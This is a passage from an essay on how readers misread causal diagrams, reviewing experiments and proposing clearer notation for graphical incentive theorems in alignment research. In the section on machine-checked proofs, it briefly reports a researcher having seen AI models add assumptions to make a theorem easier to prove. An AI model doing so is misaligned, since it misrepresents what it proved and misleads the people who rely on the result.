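The repeated questions formed a third experiment, which also measured confidence. With a diagram, the share of participants who were very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% on the weight question and rose from 41.7% to 68.8% on the diabetes question. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a diagram helps people who know little about a subject, but that people with experience struggle to reconcile it with what they already believe.

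This explanation for the results in the table is not solid, because the weight and diabetes questions differ in much more than familiarity and each subject was asked only one question. The results themselves are solid, apart from the last row, which covers only 23 people. Eight out of 13 were right without the diagram and five out of ten with it. That difference could easily be chance, although Zheng and colleagues write in their summary that people with experience "do worse".

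A fourth experiment asked how a man close to retirement could reduce the risk in his savings. Accuracy was 70.3% without causal information and 58.0% with it, whether as a diagram or as text. Zheng and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect depended on experience. If anything, accuracy fell more among people who thought they knew less about finance than others their age, the opposite of the expected pattern. In that group, 80.6% were right without causal information and 51.6% with a diagram, compared with 66.7% and 62.2% among those who thought they knew more. Causal information had no significant effect on answers to a new diabetes question in the same experiment.

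The fourth experiment also included three questions about imaginary systems, so that participants had to rely on what they were given. They answered 81.0% correctly from diagrams and 79.2% from text, but which format was better depended on the structure. When two robots each responded to several colours of light, 81.1% of participants answered correctly from the diagram and 69.4% from the text. Participants did worse with the diagram when the system was a simple chain of aliens who can plant thoughts in one another's minds.

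In the chain, Vop's thoughts reach Ker with probability 90%, and Ker's reach Ogg with probability 90%. To make Ogg think about ice cream, it is better to plant the thought in Ker, which works 90% of the time, than in Vop, which works only 81%. Of those who read the text, 78.6% chose Ker, compared with 70.2% of those who saw the diagram. Most of the difference came from people who chose Vop, at the start of the chain. They saw that a path ran from Vop to Ogg but overlooked that each step could fail.

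A follow-up, *Causal information changes how we reason*, examined the reasons people gave for their choices. Participants who saw a diagram or text about a familiar subject also used their own experience and their beliefs about which actions were feasible. They tended to make worse choices when they thought the causal model conflicted with their beliefs. The paper also cites earlier work in which people did better when they saw only the causal paths relevant to a decision, and worse when the model contained extra information.

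### Circles that help and circles that hurt

Diagrams of sets have also produced mixed results. *Deduction with Euler Circles* (Calvillo, DeLeeuw and Revlin, 2006) reports two studies, one with university students and one with retired people, in which Euler circles made participants worse at solving logic problems. In these problems, people's beliefs about the conclusion interfere with their judgement of whether it follows.

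A typical problem of this kind states that all flowers need water and that roses need water, and asks whether it follows that roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Someone who draws circles for flowers and roses inside a circle for things that need water also has to decide how to place the two inner circles relative to each other. They will probably put roses inside flowers, because roses are flowers, and the drawing will then seem to confirm the conclusion. Drawings that show more than the premises state would explain the result, but the studies did not establish that this happened.

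Other studies have found that diagrams help. McGrath and colleagues briefly cite earlier evidence that Euler diagrams make people more accurate at syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises such as "all A are B". Sato and Mineshima, in *The Efficacy of Diagrams in Syllogistic Reasoning*, found that diagrams representing sets as line segments worked as well as circles. They argue that a diagram's effectiveness depends on whether it directly shows that one set contains another or that two sets are separate.

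Venn diagrams express these relations less directly, through shading. *Interpreting logic diagrams* (Sato, Mineshima and Takemura, 2011) measured how much difference this makes by asking 27 students in Japan to match sentences to either Euler or Venn diagrams as quickly as possible. For sentences such as "all A are B" and "no A are B", students took 7.3 seconds on average with Euler diagrams and 11.1 seconds with Venn diagrams. For sentences such as "some A are B", where the correct Euler and Venn diagrams look the same, the times did not differ significantly (9.3 and 10.1 seconds).

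This is fairly weak evidence that indirect conventions take longer to read. Sato and colleagues excluded four students who got almost everything wrong, which left only 23. The test for whether the advantage of Euler diagrams depended on the type of sentence was significant only at the 0.10 level, while most studies require 0.05. The students also only had to recognise a diagram's meaning, which is easier than deriving a conclusion from it.

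The convention for overlapping circles may help explain why the results on Euler diagrams conflict. Sato and colleagues told students that a partial overlap doesn't indicate how the two sets are related, and tested them on the conventions before the experiment. Under this convention, a student who doesn't know where to put a circle can let it overlap the others without making a false claim. Another possible reason is that Calvillo and colleagues used deliberately misleading problems. None of these experiments gave the same problems to people who had learned different conventions, so we can't tell which difference matters more.

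Bauer and Johnson-Laird (1993), in *How Diagrams Can Improve Reasoning*, compared two ways of drawing the same premises. One problem had roughly these premises: Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, or both, and Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, or both. It follows that Julia is in Atlanta, or Raphael is in Tacoma and Paul is in Philadelphia. In a preliminary study, diagrams with a special symbol for each kind of "or" did not help. The diagrams in the main experiment showed the alternative possibilities explicitly, and they improved performance. A symbol for "or" only replaces one convention with another, so the reader still has to work out what it allows. An arrow in a Bayesian network is this sort of symbol, since it doesn't show the different distributions it permits.

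Even readers who know the conventions of a diagram can be influenced by features that have no meaning. *Visual bias of diagram in logical reasoning* reports that people sometimes make logical mistakes because they fail to ignore the size and shape of circles in Euler diagrams. In one experiment, participants solved syllogisms by moving circles whose size was fixed. If circle A is larger than circle B, a participant can't move A inside B, and so may never consider that all A might be B.

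To avoid false converses, readers most need to recognise when nothing follows. Sato, Wajima and Ueda, in *Strategy analysis of non-consequence inference with Euler diagrams*, note that research on diagrams has paid little attention to this skill. In their example, the premises are "all B are A" and "no C are B". The circle for C has to stay outside B, but it can be outside A, overlap A or lie entirely inside A, so the premises do not settle whether any C are A. They hypothesise that people naturally recognise this by going through the possible diagrams. Readers could do that with a few circles, but a Bayesian network represents infinitely many distributions, and the graph doesn't show any of them.

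### Arrows and the gaps between them

Arrows have more meanings than circles do. *Ten simple rules for designing graphical abstracts* calls them the most common graphical element in explanatory figures in the life sciences. It notes that an upward arrow can stand for upward movement, an increase or something positive, and that a circular arrow can stand for any period from a day to a whole life cycle. In molecular genetics, a bent arrow marks the place where a cell starts to copy a gene. The paper offers advice for authors and doesn't report an experiment, so it shows only that the same mark has several uses. Readers may still work out the right one from context.

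More direct evidence comes from the first experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who study how people read causal diagrams but drew one that was too ambiguous to use. All 1,718 participants also answered some version of a question about a blicket detector, a device used in psychology that responds to some objects and not to others. Part of the diagram was supposed to show that something had no effect. Zheng and colleagues later realised that participants may have thought it meant that the thing prevented the effect, and decided that they couldn't interpret the answers.

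Bayesian networks show the absence of a direct link by leaving out the arrow, which avoids that confusion but may make the claim easier to miss. In many laboratory tasks, people learn more easily from the presence of a feature than from its absence, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. This suggests that readers also notice arrows more easily than missing arrows, but none of the experiments on causal graphs tested this directly.

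The results only partly support the idea that readers overlook missing arrows. A reader who overlooked the missing arrow between X and Z in a chain would make the error that Rottman and Hastie found. But no arrow joined the two causes in a collider either, and the same students correctly treated those causes as independent when they didn't know the effect. Derringer and Rottman's participants made the error without seeing any arrows. Overlooking missing arrows might make the error worse, but it can't be its main cause.

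### How health researchers use their own graphs

The people in these experiments had at most a short introduction to the diagrams. Health researchers, by contrast, draw causal graphs for their own studies, usually to decide which variables to adjust for. Suppose we want to know whether exercise prevents heart disease. Age affects both, so we should compare people of the same age. But if both exercise and heart disease make people more likely to attend a certain clinic, attendance is a collider, and comparing only people who attend the clinic can create a misleading association. Researchers can use the graph to find a sufficient adjustment set, which is a set of variables that is enough to remove the distortion from common causes.

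Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed how published health research uses these graphs. A later review, *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, summarises their findings. Many studies did not report the adjustment set their own graph implied, and some added or removed variables from that set in the analysis. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have lacked confidence in their graphs or feared criticism.

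If so, the authors may have understood their graphs perfectly well and not believed them. Someone who doubts that a graph is complete might adjust for another variable to be safe, which can introduce bias if that variable is a collider. Whatever the reason, a reader can't assume that the graph in a paper determined its analysis. When the paper doesn't report the adjustment set its graph implies, the reader has to derive it and compare it with the variables the authors used.

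Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, write that it "remains unclear" how authors in such journals construct, report and apply directed acyclic graphs. Their search of four journals found 165 candidate studies, 95 of them in *The BMJ* and ten in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

### From students to alignment researchers

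None of these studies tested alignment researchers, and none used diagrams with doubled nodes or error bounds, or influence diagrams with decision and utility nodes. Most participants were students or people recruited online, and most of the causal graphs had only three or four variables. The evidence is strong that such people use information that the causal structure makes irrelevant, and that they make too little use of one cause when judging another. The evidence on whether drawing a diagram helps is much more mixed, and the results vary with the task and the conventions people have learned.

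The experiments also don't test whether people mistake a possible incentive for an actual one, which is the error that matters most for theorems about incentives. In the studies by Rehder and by Rottman and Hastie, every causal link stood for a real effect, so participants were right to assume that linked variables were related. Someone reading an influence diagram can't assume this, because an arrow may have no effect. To test for the error, researchers would have to show people a graph and several models, including one in which an arrow has no effect, and ask which models are compatible with the graph.

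Expertise probably reduces some of the errors, since anyone who has learned d-separation can check whether a path is blocked instead of relying on intuition. But it doesn't remove them completely. People who regularly work with Bayesian networks wrote the list containing the faulty rule for reordering complete subgraphs, which could delete a collider. This single case doesn't show that the picture caused the mistake, though. Experts may also be more exposed to the problem that Zheng and colleagues describe, if it is real, because they may rely on what they already believe about recommender systems when a node is labelled "user's opinions" rather than X. An experiment could test this by giving researchers the same graph with both kinds of label.

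## Notation that makes premises and converses visible

Most of the misreadings so far involve something the author knew but the diagram left out, such as a quantifier, a condition on a rule or the meaning of an arrow. Authors can write these things beside the diagram or build them into it. Existing devices for this include intervention nodes, split nodes, mechanism nodes and proof checkers. The quantifier line, converse label, effect marks, list of side conditions and fuller error mark described below are new suggestions. They borrow from what careful authors already put in their text, but nobody has tested whether they help readers.

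### Quantifiers and converses

Under the figure for a graphical theorem, the author could add a few words on which models it covers, such as "for every model with this graph" or "for some model with this graph". This would guard against mistaking a possible incentive for an actual one. The paper's text usually includes this information, but people copy figures into talks and later papers without the text. The evidence that the label would help is indirect: even Everitt and colleagues slip from "admits" to "has" when they discuss the recommender system.

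A second line could give the converse and label it proved, false or open, with a counterexample if it is false. The author has to state the converse in full, because a theorem often has more than one statement that looks like its converse. For the instrumental control criterion, the converse about some model is true but the one about every model is false, so the label "converse proved" alone would encourage readers to assume the false one.

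For some of the theorems discussed earlier, the labels would be as follows.

| Theorem | Converse | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator determines every redundant latent. | A latent that determines every redundant latent is a mediator. | False: a constant, for two coins that agree nine times in ten |
| If a mediator is natural, it is a function of every other mediator. | If a mediator is a function of every other mediator, it is natural. | Proved |
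| The simplest optimal regulators choose their action as a function of the system's state. | Regulators that choose their action as a function of the state are optimal. | False: a regulator that heats a warm room and cools a cold one |
| In an insoluble influence diagram, an observation that meets all the proposed conditions is useless. | An observation that fails any one of the conditions is useful in some model. | Open |

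Counterexamples take work to find, but they can be small. Three binary variables were enough to refute both the faulty reordering rule and the resampling theorem. An author who can't find a counterexample can still warn the reader by writing "open".

### The instrumental control criterion, redrawn

In its published form, the theorem is one sentence, and the picture that readers remember is a path:

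D ⇢ X ⇢ U

*A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node U.*

The redrawn version keeps the picture and replaces the sentence with a table and three notes.

| Graph | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No such path | No model with this graph has an instrumental control incentive on X. | Proved |
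| Such a path | At least one model with this graph has the incentive. | Proved |
| Such a path | Every model with this graph has the incentive. | False: X = D and U = X xor a hidden fair coin |

- *Incentive:* for every optimal policy, there are a situation the agent might face and an alternative decision d such that giving X the value it would have under d changes expected utility.
- *Conditions:* there is one decision, each variable has finitely many values, the noise terms are independent, and the arrows follow cause and effect with none missing.
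- *Key:* an arrow means that one variable may directly affect another, and a missing arrow means that it does not. A dashed arrow stands for a chain of any number of arrows, including none, so X may be U itself.

A utility that is always zero would refute the third claim for any graph, but readers might dismiss that as a technicality. In the xor model, there is no incentive even though both arrows represent real effects.

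The same approach applies to captions for diagrams of particular systems. Everitt and colleagues caption their recommender diagram as admitting an incentive on the user's opinions. The caption could instead begin with what the graph establishes: "Incentive ruled out in every model: original opinions, the system's model of them. Not ruled out: later opinions, clicks." If the designers reward predicted clicks instead of real ones, later opinions move to the first list.

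That move depends on there being no arrow from later opinions to predicted clicks. Everitt and colleagues warn that the prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user, and suggest training the predictor on how many clicks each post would receive if offered individually. The conditions line would be a good place to state this requirement, since the diagram shows it only as a missing arrow.

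### Keys and effect marks

Many papers already include a key to their diagrams. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explain in the caption of their first diagram that squares are decisions, circles are chance variables, diamonds are utilities and arrows are causal dependencies. That one sentence guards against switching between meanings of an arrow. A fuller key would also explain what a missing arrow means.

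Writing a key can also show that a diagram's arrows need more than one entry. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) has a diagram of Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the decision to the prediction, and notes that neither this arrow nor its reverse would be causal, so the arrow needs its own entry. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid a similar problem by leaving utilities out of their formal graphs. If one agent wants as many bicycles as possible to exist and another wants as few as possible, their utilities are related logically rather than causally, and an arrow between them would be misleading.

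Diagrams could also distinguish arrows known to carry an effect from arrows that are merely permitted, perhaps with filled and hollow arrowheads respectively. Existing papers use the same arrow for both, and its meaning differs even between two papers that Tom Everitt co-wrote. In the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, an arrow means that the function for a variable may use its parent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) draws an arrow only if the function actually depends on the parent.

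Even the stricter definition can cause confusion. To find the arrows by experiment, Kenton and colleagues hold every other variable fixed, vary W, and draw an arrow from W to V if the distribution of V changes. They state that this procedure always recovers the correct graph. But if Y = X xor a hidden fair coin, the function for Y depends on X while the distribution of Y never changes, so the procedure would omit an arrow that their definition requires. An effect mark would need a key specifying whether "effect" refers to the function or the distribution.

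Effect marks on two consecutive arrows also don't imply that the first variable affects the last. Suppose a switch sets a lamp to red or green, occasional power cuts turn the lamp off, and a sensor records only whether the lamp is on. The switch affects the lamp and the lamp affects the sensor, so both arrows get the mark, but the switch never affects the sensor. Readers who have just learned the marks might well infer that it does.

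The marks require knowledge of a particular model, so authors can't use them in a theorem about every model with a given graph. More detail on the arrows could also make readers more likely to overlook blocked paths. In Rehder's study, people seemed to respond to whether links were positive or negative while largely ignoring whether a path was blocked. The marks are probably worth using only in diagrams of real systems whose effects someone has measured.

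### Intervention nodes

Dawid's regime indicators are the most developed way to draw a causal assumption. Each indicator shows whether someone has set a variable or left it alone. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (Dawid, 2014) treats a causal graph in Pearl's style as shorthand for an augmented graph, in which every variable has its own indicator. Dawid recommends drawing the augmented graph because the shorthand "courts confusion with the purely stochastic interpretation".

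In the earlier example, age affects both exercise and heart disease, and exercise may affect heart disease. The augmented graph adds F → exercise, where F shows whether people chose their own level of exercise or someone assigned it. By d-separation, heart disease is independent of F given exercise and age, so people of the same age who exercise have the same risk whether they chose to exercise or were told to. *Deep determinism and the assessment of mechanistic interaction* (2010) calls this sort of statement "invariance across regimes". If we condition on exercise but not on age, the ordinary test detects confounding, because the path F → exercise ← age → heart disease is open and the graph no longer guarantees the independence.

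Adding an indicator for every variable doubles the number of nodes. It also doesn't make the assumptions true, and Dawid warns that purely observational data can't test these assumptions, because they compare different regimes. The diagram also keeps its arrow from age to exercise when someone assigns exercise at random, even though exercise then no longer depends on age. Richardson and Robins reformulated the diagrams partly to capture independences such as this one, which hold only under intervention.

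### Split nodes

A single-world intervention graph represents an intervention on a treatment D by splitting its node in two instead of adding a new one. *Almost exact Mendelian randomization* (2022) briefly describes the method. The first half, D, is the treatment the person would naturally have received, and it keeps the incoming arrows. The second half, d, is the value someone sets, and it takes the outgoing arrows. The outcome Y becomes Y(d), the outcome under that setting.

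In that paper's example, a confounder C affects both the treatment D and the outcome Y, and another variable Z is connected to Y only through D. Splitting D cuts the route from Z to the outcome, so d-separation shows that Z is independent of Y(d). D is generally not independent of Y(d), because C still connects them. A reader can see both facts in one graph. According to *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020), Pearl's graphs for interventions contain only the fixed version of each treatment, so they can't directly express how the natural treatment relates to the outcome under a different treatment.

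Even this notation has a quantifier that authors tend to leave out. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (2019) points out that a graph with an unspecified value d is strictly a template, which gives a different graph for each value. Each graph is called "single-world" because it covers a single setting of the treatment. This is a problem for incentive analysis because the definition of an instrumental control incentive combines two settings of the same decision, which no single-world graph can show.

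Augmented graphs and split nodes let people use d-separation for causal questions without changing its rules. This is a mathematical case for the notation, and it doesn't establish that people read the diagrams more accurately.

### Mechanism nodes

Mechanised causal graphs give each variable a second node, which stands for the rule or probabilities that determine it. These extra nodes let the graph show what would make the agent choose a different policy, which an ordinary influence diagram doesn't show.

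Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the other way, so its position (X) depends on both its choice and whether it slips. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and finding it gives a utility (U) of 1. Going right finds the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. If the cheese were usually on the left, and the mouse knew this, it would go left, so the graph has an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. The mouse would also change its choice if it usually slipped, so there is an arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D as well.

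These two arrows have different line styles. If the mouse's position had no effect on whether it found the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so the arrow from the mechanism of X would disappear. The arrow from the mechanism of U doesn't depend on anything further downstream. This difference shows that the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about its position only as a means. These arrows describe how a particular agent would behave, so unlike a path in an influence diagram, they can show that something actually shapes its choices.

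This notation makes diagrams much larger. The mouse's influence diagram has three nodes and two arrows, while the mechanised graph has six nodes and seven arrows. The experiments needed to justify the new arrows can also be demanding, since Kenton and colleagues assume in their guarantee that the agent always responds optimally and that experimenters can change each mechanism in any way they like.

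The term "mechanised" has no single definition either. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), the extra arrows all lead into the agents' decision rules, which may be chosen from several equally rational options. Jørgensen and colleagues instead use functions, so each mechanism has exactly one response to any setting of the others. As a forerunner, they mention a 2002 paper by Dawid in which no arrows enter the mechanism nodes. Readers have to check which definition a paper uses, as they do with ordinary arrows.

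### Listing what the missing arrows claim

Software can write out what a graph's missing arrows imply. DAGitty, a free program for drawing causal graphs, lists the implied conditional independences. For the burglar alarm, the three missing arrows give three statements: burglaries and earthquakes are independent, and each is independent of the phone call given the alarm. Such a list makes the graph's claims harder to overlook and takes the author almost no work to produce.

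But a list with one statement for each missing arrow can lose information. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes were independent and each had a probability of one half, the company called exactly when one of them occurred without the other, and the alarm went off at random. All three statements would be true, but the graph would be false, because it also implies that the call is independent of burglaries and earthquakes taken together, given the alarm. It is safer to state, for each variable in order, that given its parents it is independent of all the other earlier variables taken together.

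Everitt and colleagues mention PyCID, an open-source Python package for influence diagrams. A tool like this could generate the suggested recommender caption automatically by printing the variables for which each incentive is ruled out.

### Side conditions and error marks

Each step in a diagrammatic proof could have a line listing the variables covered, the order used and whether positivity is needed. For the final step in the proof about mediators and redundant latents, that line would read: "Variables: Λ′, Λ, X₁, X₂ in both diagrams. Order: Λ′, Λ, X₁, X₂. Positivity: not needed."

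Two of these entries address errors that people have made or could easily make. Sourbut applied the Frankenstein rule to diagrams with different variables, and the first entry would have shown the mismatch. Anyone using the intersection property in a proof would have to record that it needs positivity, which would alert readers that the property doesn't apply to interesting exact natural latents. The entries would make proofs longer, and experts would find most of them obvious. They also can't include a condition nobody has noticed. The original reordering rule was wrong because the people who wrote it didn't know that arrows from outside the subgraph mattered, so their list would have left that out too.

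The ε under an approximate diagram could likewise become a fuller mark that names the divergence, its direction and the constant, and states what the constant depends on. The resampling theorem shows why. With an error of ε in each premise, a bound of 9ε on the conclusion is false for KL divergence and true for Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the same "9ε" under the same diagram could mean either. The fuller marks would be

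D(P ‖ Q) ≤ 9ε, for every P (false)

JS(P, Q) ≤ 9ε, for every P (proved).

Such a mark would stop a reader from using the repaired theorem as a step in a proof that adds up KL divergences, though it would not have prevented the original mistake, which was in the algebra. To reduce clutter, authors could state a default once and mark only the exceptions.

### Checking a proof by machine

A proof checker requires an author to state every quantifier and side condition. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so readers can trust an argument without following it. The kernel would have rejected the August 2025 proof of the resampling theorem.

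Readers still have to check that the formal statement is the intended one. In Lorell's 2026 theorem about stochastic and deterministic natural latents, a single constant has to work for every distribution. If the Lean statement had let the constant depend on the distribution, the result would have been much weaker, but the kernel would still have accepted the proof. AI models wrote much of the proof, and one researcher had seen such models add assumptions to make a theorem easier to prove.

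That researcher had written a formal statement of the conjecture by hand before Lorell published the proof. With a little connecting code, Lorell's proof worked for that statement too. Two people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake in a definition, though both could misunderstand the original conjecture. The researcher also ran the proof through Comparator, a checker that is less likely than Lean's ordinary one to accept a bogus proof. This is a sensible precaution when no person has read the whole proof closely.

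When a contributor lowered the constant to 698, Claude Opus 5 audited the new version. It found no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and no axioms beyond the three standard ones. It also found that the main theorem in the files still had the old constant of 1771. Both theorems were correct, but the main one was weaker than the announced result.

The extension to any number of observables shows that the remaining risk is real. A contributor produced it with an AI model, read the definitions, was happy with them and announced the result. They then noticed that the theorem covered a weaker kind of redundancy than intended, in which all but one of the observables together determine the latent. The two kinds are the same with only two observables, so the original theorem would not have revealed the difference. Later versions cover both.

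Another easy safeguard would be to have Lean check the definitions against known examples. The earlier example of two fair bits and their xor, with the pair of bits as the latent, would have been enough. The intended definition gives that latent an error of one bit for each observable, but the weaker definition gives it an error of zero. If the files had included a line requiring an error of one bit, Lean would have rejected that line, and the contributor would have found the problem before the announcement.

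Machine checking still takes a lot of work. Before Lorell succeeded, another researcher spent about three weeks trying to get an AI model to produce a proof, then gave up. A Lean file also can't replace a diagram for someone who wants to understand why a theorem is true.

### How much can a diagram hold?

Readers have to divide their attention among all these additions. Moody's *The “Physics” of Notations* sets out nine principles for designing diagrams that people can read quickly and accurately. One is that each symbol should have exactly one meaning. Dashed arrows already break this rule, because they stand for observations in some papers, for links between mechanisms in others, and for chains of arrows in the redrawn theorem. Another is that a symbol's appearance should suggest its meaning. An arrow in a Bayesian network instead suggests an influence that may not exist.

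Moody also holds that people can distinguish only about six values of a visual feature such as shape or line style. A diagram that used every device above would need at least seven kinds of arrow: permitted, known to carry an effect, observation, chain, mechanism to variable, and the two kinds between mechanisms. The recommender diagram has five nodes, and intervention nodes would bring it to ten, which exceeds Moody's limit of seven elements, give or take two. One of Moody's suggestions for such cases is to move some of the information into text. Quantifiers, converses and side conditions are good candidates because they apply to the whole diagram.

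These principles are plausible but don't guarantee a good design. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Applications of the Physics of Notation*, Van Der Linden and Hadar (2018) examined 70 uses of the principles. They found that most designers of new notations had adopted them with little critical thought and reported few verifiable details.

The cognitive dimensions framework focuses instead on what people will do with a notation. Blackwell and Green (2002), in *Notational Systems*, stress that it is a vocabulary for discussing trade-offs, not a checklist, and that every notation highlights some information and in doing so obscures the rest. One of their terms is viscosity, or resistance to change. The redrawn theorem has low viscosity for readers, who don't need to change it, but a recommender caption that lists every excluded incentive is viscous for a designer who is still adding arrows.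 A single new arrow can make the caption wrong without any visible sign, so software should generate the caption.

Effect marks can force premature commitment, which means having to decide something before you have the information. Someone sketching a new system rarely knows which arrows carry an effect. An unmarked arrow should therefore mean "permitted", so that authors never have to guess.

Readers may also find meaning in choices made only for neatness. It Will Never Work in Theory (2012), a blog about software research, describes "secondary notation" as extra meaning that people convey through layout or colour. Readers may take a diagram's left-to-right order as the order of events, although in a re-rooted chain it need not be. The author could note this in the key.

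The quantifier line, the converse label and a short key seem worth using in every graphical theorem. Side conditions and error marks belong in proofs, where readers check individual steps. Intervention and mechanism nodes are best kept for arguments that depend on them.

### An experiment to compare the two versions

People may like a new notation without understanding it any better. In *Improving the Understandability of Conceptual Models via Abstract Notation Engineering*, Abbad-Andaloussi, Schütt and colleagues (2026) replaced recurring parts of process diagrams with single labelled symbols. Fourteen people familiar with the original notation used both versions, in varying order. They preferred the new one and rated it clearer, but did not answer significantly more questions correctly with it (p = 0.23). In interviews, participants found the symbols intuitive but had trouble working out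 how they interacted with the rest of the diagram.

Abbad-Andaloussi and colleagues suggest that the new symbols improve the experience without reducing accuracy. The study is too small to establish that, because a test with 14 people could easily miss a moderate gain or loss. It is still a useful warning about the redrawn theorem, since readers of the theorem also have to combine several pieces of information.

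A test of the redrawn theorem should give each participant only one version, because anyone who had seen the xor counterexample would remember it when reading the original. Participants would first pass a short quiz on d-separation, then read a definition of the incentive and their version of the theorem, and answer four kinds of questions.

| What participants see | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| A graph with no path through X | No incentive on X |
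| A graph with a path, and a model in which each variable copies the last | Incentive on X |
| A graph with a path, and a model in which the effects average out | No incentive on X |
| A graph with a path, and no model | Can't tell |

The last kind is the main test, because answering "incentive on X" is the false converse. The first kind is needed because a notation full of warnings might lead people to answer "can't tell" to everything. The models should differ from the counterexample in the redrawn theorem, so that participants can't just recognise it.

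A third group could see the original theorem with only the quantifier line added. If that group did as well as the one with the full version, the full version's other additions would be unnecessary. Half of each group could see nodes labelled "user's opinions" and "clicks", and the other half X and U, to test whether familiar labels lead people to assume an incentive. The researchers should also record time and confidence, since a version that takes twice as long to read needs a larger benefit to justify it.

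Suppose 40% of people answer the main question correctly with the original diagram and 60% do with the redrawn one. The study would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is probably too many to recruit from alignment researchers alone, so most participants would have to be graduate students in statistics or machine learning, with a smaller group of researchers to check whether the effect is in the same direction for them.
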